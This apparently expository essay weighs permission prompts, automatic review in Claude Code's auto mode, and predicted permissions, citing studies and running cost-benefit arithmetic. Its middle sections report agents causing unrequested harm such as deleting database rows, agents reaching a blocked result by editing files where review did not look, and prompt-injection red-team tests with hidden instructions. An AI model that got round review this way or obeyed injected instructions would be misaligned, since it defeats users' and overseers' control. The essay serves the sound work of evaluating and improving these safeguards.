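Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

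This weakens the case for typing, because the reviewer removes most harmful requests before a person sees them. If 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer stops 89% of those, only about 0.11% of the remaining requests are harmful, and the break-even loss for typing rises from $502 to about $4,500. Requests that reach a person after repeated blocks are probably harmful more often, because the agent has kept trying things the reviewer classified as dangerous. If 10% of them were harmful, a figure invented for illustration, typing would be worthwhile for any loss above about $47.

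### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

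Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who turned it on may have differed from the rest in experience or the kind of work they did. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand would also have used manual approval where errors do the most damage.

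The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, whose number could differ between modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

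Even in a session with manual approval, a person may not have approved the harmful action, because a standing rule such as `python:*` could have allowed it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect these rules rather than careless clicking. This matters little to a user choosing a mode, but it matters for judging whether people read prompts. A fair comparison would assign volunteers to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

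### What automatic review misses

The most discouraging independent test was run before the default changed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. Under auto mode, 81.0% of the harmful actions it attempted went ahead.

One reason was that auto mode never checked edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions in the test. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. But even among the actions it did check, auto mode blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no sign that an action was harmful.

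Ji and colleagues wrote their tasks to be ambiguous, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also since strengthened the reviewer. Still, the result suggests sending vague requests back to the user, who knows what they meant.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic review catches harm that isn't visible in the command. In 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without review. On 682 broader tasks, the rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without review. The auto mode runs used Claude Code's real program, but with a different company's model as the agent and another as the reviewer, so they test the design of auto mode more than the product people use. The runs without review used a different program to control the agent, which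 could account for some of the difference.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% on the hidden-harm tasks and 6.7% on the broader ones. It blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks.

The improvement came from showing the reviewing model the actual effects. When it had to predict them, it let through even less harm (3.9%) but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. People might also decide better if a prompt listed the files a command had deleted in a trial run, though the study had no human reviewers. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it offers little help with an email or a payment.

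Auto mode did better in two tests that Anthropic arranged with outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid instructions in material the agent read. It tried 72 of these attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

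That perfect score is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without any review. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a better indication of what review can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Willison, writing about the Claude result, wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

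### Asking at better moments

A product can also reduce the number of prompts by choosing when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of saving time. Each check takes a few seconds, but an error takes longer to fix the longer the agent builds on it. In one of the paper's shopping tasks, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time. The probability of getting all eight right was 0.875^8, or about 34%, so a user who checked only at the end would usually have to search for an error and wait for the agent to redo the work.

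Their model uses the chance of success at each step and the time needed to check for errors, find them and redo the work. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. The researchers tested it with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game.

Tasks took 13.5% less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end (229 seconds on average, versus 265). The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having checks along the way.

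The comparison was with one check per task, not with a prompt for every action, so it is better evidence for asking a few times instead of once than for cutting fifty prompts to five. Six of each participant's seven tasks also contained an error, far more than most users would tolerate from an agent. The model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. That assumption doesn't hold for an email sent to the wrong person, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

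### Predicting what the user would say

An assistant can also ask less often by learning a person's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. A model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of people with similar preferences.

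The model was right 85.1% of the time, but 69% of the answers were "always share", so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. With none of a person's earlier answers to learn from, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than allowing everything. Answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

The model granted 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused. Using only its high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. The model was also least accurate where errors are most serious, with 59.1% accuracy for payment details. The test excluded answers in which people asked the assistant to check again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

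A system that perfectly predicted people's permission choices would also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Predicted permissions therefore seem best suited to data such as hobbies, where people mostly agree and a wrong guess does little harm.

### Three requests

Suppose first that an agent wants to read a file in the programmer's project, and that one such request in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of harm. People in Yan's study refused 59.6% of overreaching requests, and at that rate a tap would prevent about 6 cents of harm per request. They took about eight seconds per prompt, which costs 20 cents at $90 an hour, so the agent should read the file without asking. A file of passwords is an exception, and the simplest protection is to block access to it unless the task needs it.

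Sending a single email should require a tap. The user usually can't take the email back and may be the only one who knows whether the recipient should have it. If 1% of proposed emails are harmful and the average loss is $200, a tap prevents $1.19 of harm per email at Yan's catch rate. It costs about 50 cents, of which 20 cents is for time and 30 cents is for the 6% of useful actions that Yan's participants refused. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the tap would prevent only 27 cents of harm, less than it costs. The prompt therefore has to show the recipient, text and any attachment clearly, and appear rarely enough that people read it.

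Typing would add little for an ordinary email. Even if it caught every harmful email that the tap missed, it would prevent only another 81 cents of harm and take 50 cents' worth of time. It would be worthwhile only if it led people to abandon fewer than about six in 100 harmless emails. For a message to 5,000 customers, with a possible loss of $20,000, raising the catch rate by just five percentage points would be worth $10, so asking the sender to type the number of recipients would be reasonable.

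Permanent access to all files is the strongest case for typing, because one answer covers many later actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the agent takes 500 actions under the permission, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. How much harm typing prevents depends on what happens to those 500 actions if having to type deters the user from granting the permission.

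If the user has to approve each of them with a tap, the prompts cost about $100 of time and, at the testers' rate, catch only 13.6% of the harm. At the refusal rates from the file-permission experiment, typing is then worth its cost only if the loss is above about $1,640. If automatic review replaces the taps and catches 89%, the break-even loss is about $3. Someone who has deliberately chosen permanent access may be much harder to deter than a person reviewing a game. But even if typing stopped only one in 50 harmful grants, it would be worth its cost for any loss above about $71.

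The designer should also offer a smaller permission that takes only a tap, such as access to one folder until the task ends.
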